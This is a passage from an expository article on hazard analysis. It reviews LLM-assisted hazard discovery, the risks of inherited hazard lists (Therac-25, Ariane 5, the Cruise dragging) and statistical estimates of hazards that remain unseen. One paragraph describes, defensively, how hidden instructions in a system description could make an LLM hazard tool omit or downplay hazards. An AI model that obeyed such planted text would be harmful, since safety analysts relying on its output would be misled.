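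The explanations show that people understood and used the reports, which is worthwhile. But someone who reads a fuller list of risks can repeat more of them, so the count of risks does not show that readers found any hazards for themselves. The count also does not test the value of incidents, because everyone read about a past incident before the final choice, whichever documents they received. In one of these incidents, an image model labelled a Black couple as gorillas.

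Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their choices after reading the documents. Rao and colleagues link this to greater caution, and some participants wrote that they would proceed more carefully. Confidence fell more with RiskRAG, but the difference was not significant. The researchers had deliberately paired models of similar quality, so the study could not show whether caution led to better decisions.

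### From thousands of reports to an FMEA

Software can look for themes across a whole archive instead of matching one product with a few incidents. In *From BERTopic to SysML*, Mbaye, Walsh and colleagues tried this at NASA for a drone that would monitor wildfires. They had no accident history for drones used this way, so they searched 13,936 records of wildfires and 139 drone reports from ASRS, NASA's confidential reporting scheme. These records cover similarity in surroundings and in function, two of the kinds an analyst might look for.

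The researchers used topic modelling, which groups documents with similar language and describes each group with a few typical words. It produced 48 topics, which they reduced to 35 by merging similar ones and removing one poor-quality topic. They judged 29 of these relevant to the drone.

A topic is only a list of words, and it may not identify a hazard. "Bridge, link, drone, lost, lost link" suggests that the operator could lose contact with the drone, but "rain, received, precipitation, light, area" seems to describe only the weather. An engineer still has to read the reports behind a topic to write an entry in the hazard analysis.

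The researchers did this for one topic, drones flying in controlled airspace without permission. They identified the failure mode from three pilots' reports as a failed geofence, a software boundary that should keep a drone out of restricted areas. They listed pilot error and faulty equipment as possible causes, then entered the results in a fault tree and an FMEA table.

The reports support these entries only loosely. One pilot had misread a line on a chart and did not mention a geofence. Another had relied on the manufacturer's geofence and later learned that it differed from the official airspace. The researchers listed this case under faulty equipment, but it sounds like a mistaken assumption about working equipment. An analyst should therefore mark both causes "inferred" and could add a third, that the pilot expects the geofence to cover all restricted airspace.

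Topic modelling is also likely to miss rare events, because a single strange accident seldom forms a topic. When the researchers added records from another half-year, two new topics appeared, including one about landowners who start fires by burning debris. The software's results vary somewhat between runs, so the researchers could not clearly separate new topics from old ones.

Mbaye and colleagues showed that engineers can get from an archive to an FMEA entry this way, although a drone engineer would almost certainly have thought of a lost link already. The paper leaves studies with experienced analysts to future work, so we don't yet know whether the method finds anything those analysts would miss.

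### Generating new accidents from old ones

A search can return only accidents that somebody has reported. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes HaGen, a tool meant to go beyond those accidents by inventing scenarios in the style of ASRS reports. The analyst chooses an outcome, such as a diverted flight, and can also specify conditions such as clear skies. A language model selects contributing factors from fixed lists, including weather, light and phase of flight, and writes a story that connects them. The tool also shows the most similar real reports, so the analyst can check the scenario against them.

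A second version, HaGen+, uses an older algorithm to choose the factors and a language model only for the story. The algorithm looks for combinations with a high plausibility score:

π = δ₁ ÷ C(*p*, 1) + δ₂ ÷ C(*p*, 2) + … + δₚ ÷ C(*p*, *p*)

Here *p* is the number of proposed causes, C(*p*, *k*) is the number of possible groups of *k* of those causes, and δₖ is the number of those groups that appear with the chosen outcome in at least one past report. Each of these groups counts once, no matter how many reports contain it, so the score is not a probability.

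Mascia and colleagues give an example with two causes, *a* and *b*. Past reports link the outcome to *a* and to the pair, but not to *b*. One of the two single causes has a precedent, and so does the only pair, so the score is 1/2 + 1/1 = 1.5. The arithmetic is right, but the example could not occur under the paper's definition. Any report that contains both causes also contains *b*, so both single causes would have a precedent and the score would be 2. With two causes, the score can take only four values.

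| What past reports with this outcome contain | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither cause | 0 |
| One of the causes | 0.5 |
| Both causes, but never in the same report | 1 |
| Both causes in the same report | 2 |

The table shows that the score gives less credit to new findings. An analyst would hope to learn about two familiar causes that have never occurred together, but such a pair scores half as much as one already on record. A cause that nobody has reported adds nothing to the score. If the robot company had used such a score, a footrest sliding under the bumper would have earned no points until somebody reported it.

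The algorithm rejects scenarios that are too close to a past event. It requires a Jaccard distance above 0.1, where the distance is 1 minus the number of shared factors divided by the number of distinct factors across both events. Two events that have 13 factors each and differ in only one already have a distance of 1 − 12/14, or 0.14, so the rule excludes little besides copies.

The first version of HaGen often failed to follow instructions. Mascia and colleagues tested three small language models, with and without extra training on 1,000 reports, and with either no examples or three in the prompt. They counted a scenario as invalid if it had the wrong format, used a category not on the lists, or described a different outcome from the requested one.

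| Model | Extra training | Invalid with no examples | Invalid with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | No | 4% | 13% |
| Ministral | No | 47% | 23% |
| Phi | No | 39% | 43% |
| Llama | Yes | 97% | 12% |
| Ministral | Yes | 98% | 81% |
| Phi | Yes | 86% | 81% |

Extra training usually made the results worse, often because the model described the wrong outcome. The researchers chose Llama with three examples and no extra training. It produced more invalid results than Llama with no examples, but its valid scenarios were much closer to real reports. All three models date from 2024, so current ones would probably make fewer such errors. The validity check covers only a scenario's form and categories, so a valid scenario can still be nonsense.

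To measure realism, the researchers compared each scenario with 1,993 real reports they had set aside. The average Jaccard distance to the nearest report was 0.54 for the chosen version of HaGen. HaGen did clearly better than random combinations of factors, but its results were not significantly different from those of six older algorithms. The language model therefore contributed mainly the story, which the older algorithms cannot write. HaGen+ avoids invalid combinations, and the realism of its stories varied much less.

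This test has the same bias as the plausibility score, because the best result is an exact match with a real report. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario can be plausible without resembling a past event, and suggest that expert ratings could capture such cases. They also note that ASRS has few catastrophic accidents, since people have to survive an event to report it. The researchers checked whether each scenario resembled a real report. They could have run a more useful test by counting how many of the 1,993 reports they kept aside the tool had anticipated.

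### Hazard analysis without past incidents

A language model can also suggest hazards without searching an archive. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes this for developers who have no safety training and little time. It uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts with losses people want to avoid. The analyst works back from each loss to the hazards that could lead to it, then designs controls and asks how those controls could fail.

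Their example is an app that recommends walking trails. With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 groups of people the app could affect and 145 losses. From these, the model produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2. They then used the model to merge similar hazards, with a person deciding how finely to divide them, which left 50.

One of the 50 hazards is that the app recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated it without such a systematic analysis. Other entries are closer to missing features, such as the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring the app. The raw count of 1,159 entries is a poor measure of success because each of the 50 hazards had appeared about 23 times on average in different words. The paper gives one worked example and does not compare the process with developers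 working alone, so it shows that the process takes little effort but not that it finds more hazards.

Past incidents might correct some weaknesses of this approach. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of language models in safety engineering, lists recurring problems, including generic or duplicate entries, weak safeguards and missed rare hazards. Real reports could make generic entries more specific, but they are less likely to help with rare hazards, because an archive contains few examples of those.

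The tools also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) lists hazards that a language-model tool identified when its developers used it to analyse itself. Instructions hidden in a system description could make the tool leave out or play down a hazard, and details from one product's analysis could end up in another's. The tool could also present the list from a single run as settled when a second run would give a different one. Repeating the analysis several times and keeping every distinct hazard would reduce this last problem. Each run costs about $2, so the main burden would be the time people spend reading the results.

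## What goes wrong when a hazard list is inherited from an earlier system or another domain?

An analyst who takes a hazard list from a search tool, a standard or an earlier product usually gets the entries without the conditions that made them true. An entry that was correct for the machine it was written for can be wrong for another. Copied risk sections in model cards have the same weakness.

Suppose the company designing the delivery robot buys its wheeled base from a maker of warehouse robots and receives that maker's hazard list with it. One entry is "the robot keeps pushing against something it has hit", and the safeguard is to reverse half a metre after any contact. The entry depends on at least four unwritten assumptions.

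| Assumption about | In the warehouse | On the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | The robot nearly always hits shelves or pallets. | The robot can hit a person, who may fall. |
| Defences | A rear sensor checks that the way back is clear. | The company left out the rear sensor to save money. |
| Control | A trained worker nearby can press a stop button. | A remote attendant watches several robots. |
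| Harms that count | Damaged goods and injured staff | Injured passers-by and people whose way the robot blocks |

On the pavement, the safeguard itself could hurt someone. A Starship robot in Arizona hit a woman and then reversed towards her, which could have hurt her.

Accidents with a radiotherapy machine, a rocket and a robotaxi show how such assumptions can cause harm. The engineers reused software or relied on a familiar safe response, and kept the assumptions that came with it. None of these is a documented case of engineers copying a hazard list, and the accidents don't show how often copied lists cause harm.

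### A defence that the next machine lacked

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave six people massive overdoses. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, so the account in Leveson's *Medical Devices* relies on lawsuits, government records and letters.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, because the equipment that produced and spread the X-rays absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive far too much radiation. Leveson calls this the basic hazard of machines with both modes.

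Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which made the Therac-25, had earlier helped build the Therac-20, which had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of the software. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied instead on software, some of which came from the Therac-20 and the even older Therac-6.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. One part of the program had already read the first entry and did not check again, while another moved the turntable to match the correction. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180, and died five months later. The same software error killed another patient in Tyler that spring.

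*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that the Therac-20 contained this error too. When new students at the University of Chicago edited the treatment settings in unusual ways, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week. Its protective circuits kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt. A physicist there traced the blown fuses to the software error only after hearing what had happened in Tyler.

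An analyst who searched the Therac-20's record for injuries would have found none from this error and might have concluded that the software was safe. The blown fuses were better evidence of whether it was. Anyone who inherits a hazard list should therefore ask how often the old system's defences were triggered, as well as how many accidents it had.

AECL's hazard analysis of the Therac-25, a fault tree from March 1983, left out software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. AECL put the probability of "Computer selects wrong mode" at 4 in a billion, without justification. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the machines and told users that they were safer by a factor of at least 100,000. When a patient at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed unexplained skin damage, staff did not believe that the machine had delivered an overdose, partly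 because of this claim.

Leveson suspects that AECL got this figure by multiplying the failure rate of a switch by those of other interlocks. That calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and it leaves out the software.

Hardware interlocks on an inherited list are also worth rechecking. Leveson warns in a later article, *The Therac-25*, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. An entry that names an interlock as the safeguard should therefore record what operates it.

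### Software outside its original flight path

The Therac-25 accidents were unusual in that coding errors contributed to them. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents have come from faulty requirements, such as those that mishandle a condition in the system's surroundings. The first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996, is a clear example.

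The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the rocket's loss to the two units that measured its position and movement. Their design was almost the same as on Ariane 4. One function aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for a while after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, and crews had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function, but engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

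Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 early in the flight. A number related to that speed became too large for the software to convert to a smaller format, which caused an error. The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

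Nobody appears to have checked that belief against the new flight path. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so the tests based on the specification did not include it. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the problem.

The backup did not help, because it ran the same software. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, which makes sense for a random hardware fault because the second unit will probably still work. But according to the European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), both units failed simultaneously.

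The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought every mission-critical device should come with a statement of its operating limits. Hazard lists should likewise state where each entry applies. For example, "Horizontal speed stays within the safe range" should include the condition "on an Ariane 4 flight path". Without it, the entry looks like a fact about the software, and the next team may not know what to check.

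### Pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

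| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio. |
| 5.8 | The car detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet. |

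Pulling over is normally the right thing to do after a minor collision. Engineers call the result a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk is not necessarily as low as possible. Pulling over works for human drivers because they usually know roughly what they have hit. Exponent, the consultancy that wrote the technical report, accepted that an attentive driver would not have driven on without investigating.

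The car lacked that information. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent blamed errors in locating the woman, identifying which part of the car had hit her, and determining the car's own position. One of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

Koopman suggests that the design may have been influenced by public criticism of Cruise cars for repeatedly stopping in the street and blocking traffic. If so, a safeguard against blocked roads created a more serious hazard. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move could have prevented the dragging. The staff connected about three seconds after the car first stopped, so the car would have had to wait only that long, plus the time they needed to understand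 what they saw.

"Never move after a collision" would be a poor rule to pass on, because a car stopped on a railway crossing may need to move at once. A more useful entry is "the car moves after a collision before locating everyone around it", which leaves designers free to choose a response for each situation.

The main report, which a law firm wrote and Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, covers what the company told officials and does not assess the safety of the cars. Parts of Exponent's report are redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise as favourably as possible. But the timings make the car look worse than the company's first public account did, so Cruise had little reason to invent them.

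### When the pilot's work moves into the aircraft

Aircraft designers begin with a functional hazard assessment, a table that lists what the aircraft must do, how each function could fail and how serious the result would be. They use it to decide how rigorously to design and test each part. If the table is wrong, they may carefully test the aircraft against the wrong requirements.

In *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues examine what this method misses when aircraft become more autonomous. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot is expected to deal with severe weather, and failing to do so counts as human error. Training and licensing address that error, so it may not appear among the design hazards. Without a pilot, the aircraft itself must avoid the storm. A company that inherits the old hazard table could therefore omit a whole group of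 hazards that used to be the pilot's responsibility.

The harms also change. With nobody on board, a crash mainly endangers other aircraft and people on the ground. Losing the aircraft over a city is then much worse than losing it over empty countryside, so one inherited severity rating can't cover both.

Mbaye and colleagues also want the assessment to include hazards that arise when nothing has failed, such as an unexpected interaction between the aircraft and its surroundings. These hazards are hard to identify in a new kind of aircraft because few people have experience with it. They suggest using records from piloted aircraft, since pilots and automated systems perform many of the same functions. But they warn that some records come from voluntary reports and are incomplete, and that an analyst has to decide which records still apply.

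### Which hazards the road-vehicle standards cover

Hazard lists can also inherit entries from safety standards. Kästner's *Safety* names ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, among others. These standards and a newer one on AI cover different kinds of problems. The examples below are invented.

| Document | Main concern | Example for a driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | The speed controller crashes and the car keeps accelerating. |
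| ISO 21448 | Systems that work as designed but cannot handle a situation, and foreseeable misuse | Low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera. |
| UL 4600 | Evidence that an autonomous product is safe | The company has not considered people lying in the road. |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | The training images include too few wheelchair users. |

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. The standard is mainly a procedure, with examples, for finding and rating hazards, so a company cannot copy a finished list from it. The company rates each hazard by its severity, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm. These ratings determine how rigorous the safety work must be, from level A to the strictest, D.

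A hazard's level depends partly on how easily a driver could avoid the harm. A life-threatening hazard in a common driving situation gets level B if almost any driver could easily do so, but level D if avoiding the harm is difficult or impossible. If a company copies a level B rating from an ordinary car to a driverless one, that rating still depends on a driver being there.

ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that the definition in ISO 26262 leaves out. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes the two standards as complementary. The Cruise accident shows why both are necessary. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and Koopman concludes that engineers must also consider what a working system cannot do. A list restricted to malfunctions might include "the brakes fail" but omit "the car does not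 recognise that someone is underneath it".

UL 4600 comes closest to solving the problem of inherited hazard lists, because its long lists of topics serve as prompts. A company has to build a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. It can set many of the listed topics aside if it explains why they do not apply. That explanation records the company's assumption, so a later team can check whether it still holds. But the method depends on honest explanations, and a company could copy those from an earlier product too.

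ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the approach of the two ISO standards to AI. It covers how weaknesses in data, training or the model can lead to unsafe outputs, and it also applies once the vehicle is in use. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard and later replace or withdraw.

An analyst should record the name and edition of any standard. The National Academies report, for example, cites the 2011 edition of the ISO 26262 vocabulary, although a second edition came out in 2018.

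### What learned components add

The likelihoods and operating conditions in an inherited hazard list may no longer hold once a system contains a learned model, even if the list includes every hazard. According to the National Academies, the international committee on AI standards acknowledges that many current safety standards do not directly consider machine learning and that some forbid certain uses of it.

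The likelihoods in an inherited hazard list can be far off. The National Academies report contrasts a 5 per cent error rate, which it calls excellent on a well-known image test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers expect from critical systems. The comparison is rough because the error rate is per image, while engineers usually state failure rates per hour of use. Still, an analyst who replaces a conventional sensor with a learned detector can't reuse the old sensor's failure rate for the detector.

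An inherited hazard list may be valid only for driving by day in good weather. A human driver can easily tell when those conditions end, but a driverless car needs its own way to detect darkness or fog. The National Academies warn that if the car uses a learned model for this, that model will also make mistakes. Those mistakes are another possible cause of a hazard.

A model's errors also depend on where people use it. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may perform worse at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas, because cases that were rare in training become common. The error rates change even though the software and the list of errors stay the same.

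Testing can reveal some of these differences before release. According to the National Academies report, however, it cannot show whether the unfamiliar objects used in testing represent those the system will encounter later. The list therefore needs to include a way to notice new situations during use and revise the entries.

### Human errors on railways and in aircraft

Inherited lists can still be useful, even across industries. Irshad and Walsh (2024), in *Identifying Human Errors and Error Mechanisms from Accident Reports Using Large Language Models*, compared human errors in rail and aviation accidents to see whether lessons from elsewhere could apply to a new kind of aircraft with little history.

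The researchers started with 3,826 usable aviation records and 2,979 from railways. Software grouped the records into 260 aviation topics and 208 rail topics. The researchers discarded topics that were unclear, purely mechanical or caused by something outside the operation, such as a bird strike. They then merged similar topics, searched the records for causes and identified 14 human errors in aviation and nine on railways.

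Three errors appeared in both industries: not following operating procedures, not maintaining the right speed, and misreading a signal. The researchers then judged which of the remaining errors could apply in the other industry.

| | From rail to aviation | From aviation to rail |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found in both industries | 3 | 3 |
| Other errors judged applicable | 4 of 6 | 3 of 11 |
| Total | 7 of 9 | 6 of 14 |

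Most of the rail errors therefore applied to aviation, but fewer than half of the aviation errors applied to rail. Ten of the 20 distinct errors applied to both industries. Irshad and Walsh conclude that most errors and their causes can inform the other industry if they are not specific to one industry and an engineer interprets them. The first condition makes this conclusion easier to reach because it excludes many of the errors that would not transfer, such as forgetting to extend the landing gear.

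Hazards taken from another domain need to be reinterpreted for the new one. For aircraft, the railway hazard "poor signalling" became air traffic controllers giving pilots poor information, and "habitual driving", in which a train driver acts out of routine, became habitual piloting. A team that copied the railway wording would probably dismiss both entries as irrelevant to aircraft.

The causes of errors transferred between the two industries better than the errors themselves. Only one of the three shared errors, misreading a signal, had a cause that appeared in both sets of reports (inattention). Yet the researchers judged that every cause found for these three errors in one industry could also apply in the other. The rail reports described causes in more detail, so they could fill gaps in the aviation reports. This is a good reason to look outside one's own industry even when it has plenty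 of accident records.

The study is encouraging but limited. Irshad and Walsh relied on engineering judgment to decide what transferred, and did not test whether the borrowed errors later caused accidents. They also inferred some aviation causes, for example adding "high workload" when an accident happened during landing, even if the report did not mention it.

People in both industries get tired and distracted, and badly designed displays confuse them, so their errors have much in common. The machines may have less in common, and the study gives no reason to expect that an interlock, a flight path or a detector's error rate will transfer as well as human errors do.

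### A test for an inherited entry

An analyst can check each inherited entry with five questions drawn from the cases above. No trial has measured how well the questions work.

1. **Surroundings:** In what range of places, speeds, weather and people was the entry true, and does the new system stay within it?
2. **Defences:** What prevented harm in the old system, and does the new one still have it?
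3. **Control:** Who or what had to notice the problem and respond, and can the new system notice as much?
4. **Harms:** Who could the hazard hurt now, and could the safeguard hurt anyone?
5. **Evidence:** Which test or record from the new system supports these answers?

If the first four answers are unchanged and supported by evidence, the analyst can keep the entry. If any answer has changed, the analyst should rewrite the entry and rate it again. If nobody knows an answer, the analyst should keep the entry on the list, mark it "not known", and name someone to find out. At Tempe, the second question would have drawn attention to the Volvo's emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

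The warehouse robot's entry fails on all four assumptions. The delivery company could replace it with "the robot moves after a contact while someone is beside or beneath it". Under the new safeguard, the robot would stay still and alert the attendant, who would let it move only after checking the cameras. The company could test this with a dummy lying behind the robot, and with the video connection switched off. It would also have to ask the same five questions about the new safeguard, because a robot that stays still might be standing on somebody's foot.

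## How much does a list built from the past miss, and how can the gap be searched?

Even a carefully checked list from the past contains only hazards that somebody has recorded. An analyst can find some gaps by comparing one set of records with another, as Kumar and colleagues did when they found that a test suite for AI agents had no cases of unprovoked failure. But this comparison misses any hazard absent from both sets. Two statistical estimates give a rough idea of how much is still missing, and analysts can use several methods to search for new hazards without starting from a list.

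### The chance that the next report is a surprise

Suppose an analyst has sorted 400 reports about delivery robots by type of hazard, and 24 of them are the only report of their type. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next report will show a new type:

chance of a new type ≈ *f*₁ ÷ *n* = 24 ÷ 400 = 6 per cent

Here *n* is the number of reports and *f*₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. We can see why this works by taking one report out of the pile and treating it as the next to arrive. It would show a new type only if no other report had the same type, which is true of 24 of the 400 reports, or 6 per cent. If the rate stays at 6 per cent, the chance of at least one new type in the next ten reports is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46 per cent.

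The estimate assumes that the next report will come about in the same way as earlier ones. It can be badly wrong if the company moves its robots to a snowier city, changes their software or starts collecting reports differently. It also assumes that the reports are independent. If two newspapers describe the same strange accident and the analyst counts both articles, that type of accident no longer appears only once, so the estimate comes out too low.

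The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the types. The analyst could treat "the robot blocks someone's way" as one type or split it into ramps, doorways and crossings. The finer division will usually produce more types with a single report, and so a higher estimate from the same 400 reports.

The analyst can't work out from a 6 per cent chance how many types are missing. There could be three unseen types that each account for 2 per cent of reports, or 600 that each account for 0.01 per cent. In the second case, the analyst could read thousands more reports and still miss most of the types. The estimate also doesn't measure severity or cover slow or scattered harms that are rarely reported.

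Software-testing researchers have used the same reasoning to estimate how likely further random tests are to reveal new behaviour in a program. A robotaxi company could apply it to its driving logs by counting every unexpected stop or request for remote help as a report. The logs would include near misses that public crash files leave out. But the company would need to count again after a major software change, because the old logs record a car that behaved differently.

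### Two teams that work separately

The second estimate uses capture-recapture, a method that comes from counting wild animals. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch suggests what share of the whole population was in the first batch.

For hazards, two teams analyse the same system separately. Suppose the first finds 40 hazards, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so one can guess that it found half of all the hazards there are. Its 30 hazards would then be half of 60:

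total ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

*n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of hazards each team found, and *m* is the number both found. Together the teams found 50 different hazards, which leaves about 10 that neither found.

Now suppose both teams first read the same list of past accidents. They still find 40 and 30 hazards, but the list leads them to more of the same ones, so the overlap rises to 28.

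| | Separate work | Shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on both teams' lists | 20 | 28 |
| Different hazards found | 50 | 42 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 43 |
| Estimated number unseen | 10 | 1 |

The teams with the shared list have found eight fewer hazards, yet the estimate suggests they have almost finished. If there are really 60 hazards, they have missed 18.

The formula can also fail even when the teams work separately, because some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 30 obvious hazards, of which each team finds 80 per cent, and 30 obscure ones, of which each finds 10 per cent. On average, each team finds 27 hazards, 19.5 of which the other team also finds. The formula then gives a total of about 37 instead of 60. An estimate from two teams with similar training is therefore best read as a minimum. Teams with very different skills find fewer of the same hazards,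 which can make the estimate too high.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many faults remain after two reviewers have checked the same work. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports figures that suit the same calculation. One analyst used FMEA and another used STPA, a method that starts from how a system is controlled, to examine a car's collision-avoidance system, which looks for obstacles, warns the driver and brakes if the driver does not respond. The STPA analyst found 22 hazards, and the FMEA analyst, who worked later without seeing those results, found 21. The researchers counted 13 as shared, which makes 30 different hazards in all.

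The formula gives 22 × 21 ÷ 13, or about 36 hazards, so roughly six would be missing from both lists. But two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each. Merging those pairs would leave 19 hazards on the FMEA list and an overlap of 11, which would raise the estimate to 38 and the number missing to about eight. The two analysts also used different methods, which may have reduced the overlap and made both estimates too high.

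Neither analyst found any hazards that the researchers classified as human error. The researchers suggest this is because the system involves little human input, although it does warn a driver and wait for a response. If both analysts overlooked the driver, the formula could not reveal the omission, because it assumes that the hazards they missed were about as easy to find as the ones they found.

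### Starting from control instead of failure

Hong and colleagues used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with a language model to analyse a walking-trail app. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe four steps in their STPA handbook. For a delivery robot with a remote attendant, the steps could go as follows.

1. List the losses to avoid, such as an injured passer-by, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as "the robot moves while someone is against it". Turn each hazard around to get a safety constraint: "the robot must not move while someone is against it".
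2. Draw the control structure, which records who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The attendant tells the software to stop or continue, and the software commands the wheels. The cameras, the bumper and a video link supply the information.
3. Take each command in turn and ask how it could lead to a hazard.
4. Ask why someone or something might give the unsafe command, and why the system might fail to carry out a safe one.

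In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe.

| What is wrong with the command | Example for the command "stop" |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed. | The software does not stop the robot for a person ahead. |
| It is given when it causes harm. | The software stops the robot on a ramp that a wheelchair user needs. |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. | The software stops the robot only after it has hit someone. |
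| It ends too soon or lasts too long. | The robot moves off again while someone is still in front of it. |

These resemble HAZOP guidewords, but the analyst applies them to commands instead of to every component and output. In the fourth step, the analyst identifies the causes. For example, the robot may move off too soon because the video normally arrives two seconds late. The attendant sees a clear pavement and presses "continue", but a child has stepped in front of the robot since the picture was taken. The software carries out the command because the company has given the attendant the final say. The video link, the attendant and the software have all worked as the company expected.

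An FMEA of the video link would probably have rows for a lost picture and a frozen one, but it might have no row for a normal delay, because a normal delay is not a failure. Leveson and Thomas's main argument for STPA is that methods like FMEA, which examine parts separately, can miss accidents in which working parts interact unsafely. Such methods assume that each part behaves the same alone as in the whole system, and that accidents happen because parts fail.

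One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect the landing so that the software could switch the engines off. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them. The programmers had the software start reading the sensors early to spread out the processor's work. The software treated the false signals as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

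In a less serious case, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When the cars were parked on moving ferries, the devices worked as their makers intended and disabled the cars, so nobody could drive them off the boats.

Leveson and Thomas slightly overstate the problem when they say that breaking a system into parts cannot identify causes like these. An analyst can put any event in a fault tree, including a false signal from a working sensor, but a list of failed parts does not prompt the analyst to think of it. Accident reports sometimes do, as with the radar conflict at Tempe, but only after the interaction has happened.

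### How STPA compares in tests

According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found and many more causes, and took much less time. The results of two published comparisons contradict parts of this claim.

In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, eight hazards appeared only on the FMEA list, including a failure to hand control from automatic to manual braking and an attacker impersonating a sensor. Only the STPA analyst found that the car might brake unnecessarily. The researchers saw no major difference in the types of hazard the two methods found. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially about late or missing signals, while FMEA gave each hazard a score for ranking. Each method had only one analyst, so the results could reflect the people as much as the methods, but they do show that STPA does not always find everything FMEA finds.

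The same study offers some support for Leveson's argument. Interactions between components made up 18 per cent of the hazards that only STPA found, and none of those that only FMEA found. But both groups were very small, and 18 per cent is about two hazards.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports results that favour STPA more clearly. The researchers divided 21 students into three groups and trained each group in fault trees, FMEA and STPA. Each group then analysed a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, using a different technique for each, so that every technique was tried on all three systems. The researchers counted the software safety requirements that each group wrote, such as a rule about when a train door may open.

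| Technique | Average share of requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took the longest, contrary to the handbook's claim, but it also produced the most requirements. Per minute of work, it produced about 10 per cent more than FMEA and 45 per cent more than fault trees.

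The researchers define the first column as the number of requirements found with one technique, divided by the number found with all of them. The three shares add up to exactly 100 per cent, so they appear to be shares of everything the students wrote, repeats included. If the techniques had found some of the same requirements and the researchers had counted each of those once, the total would be more than 100. The shares do not show that STPA found 44 per cent of the requirements the systems needed.

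The task may also have disadvantaged fault trees, because a tree that starts from a single hazard is a poor way to produce a broad list of requirements. The students had two hours of training in each technique, so the results are weak evidence of how experienced analysts would perform.

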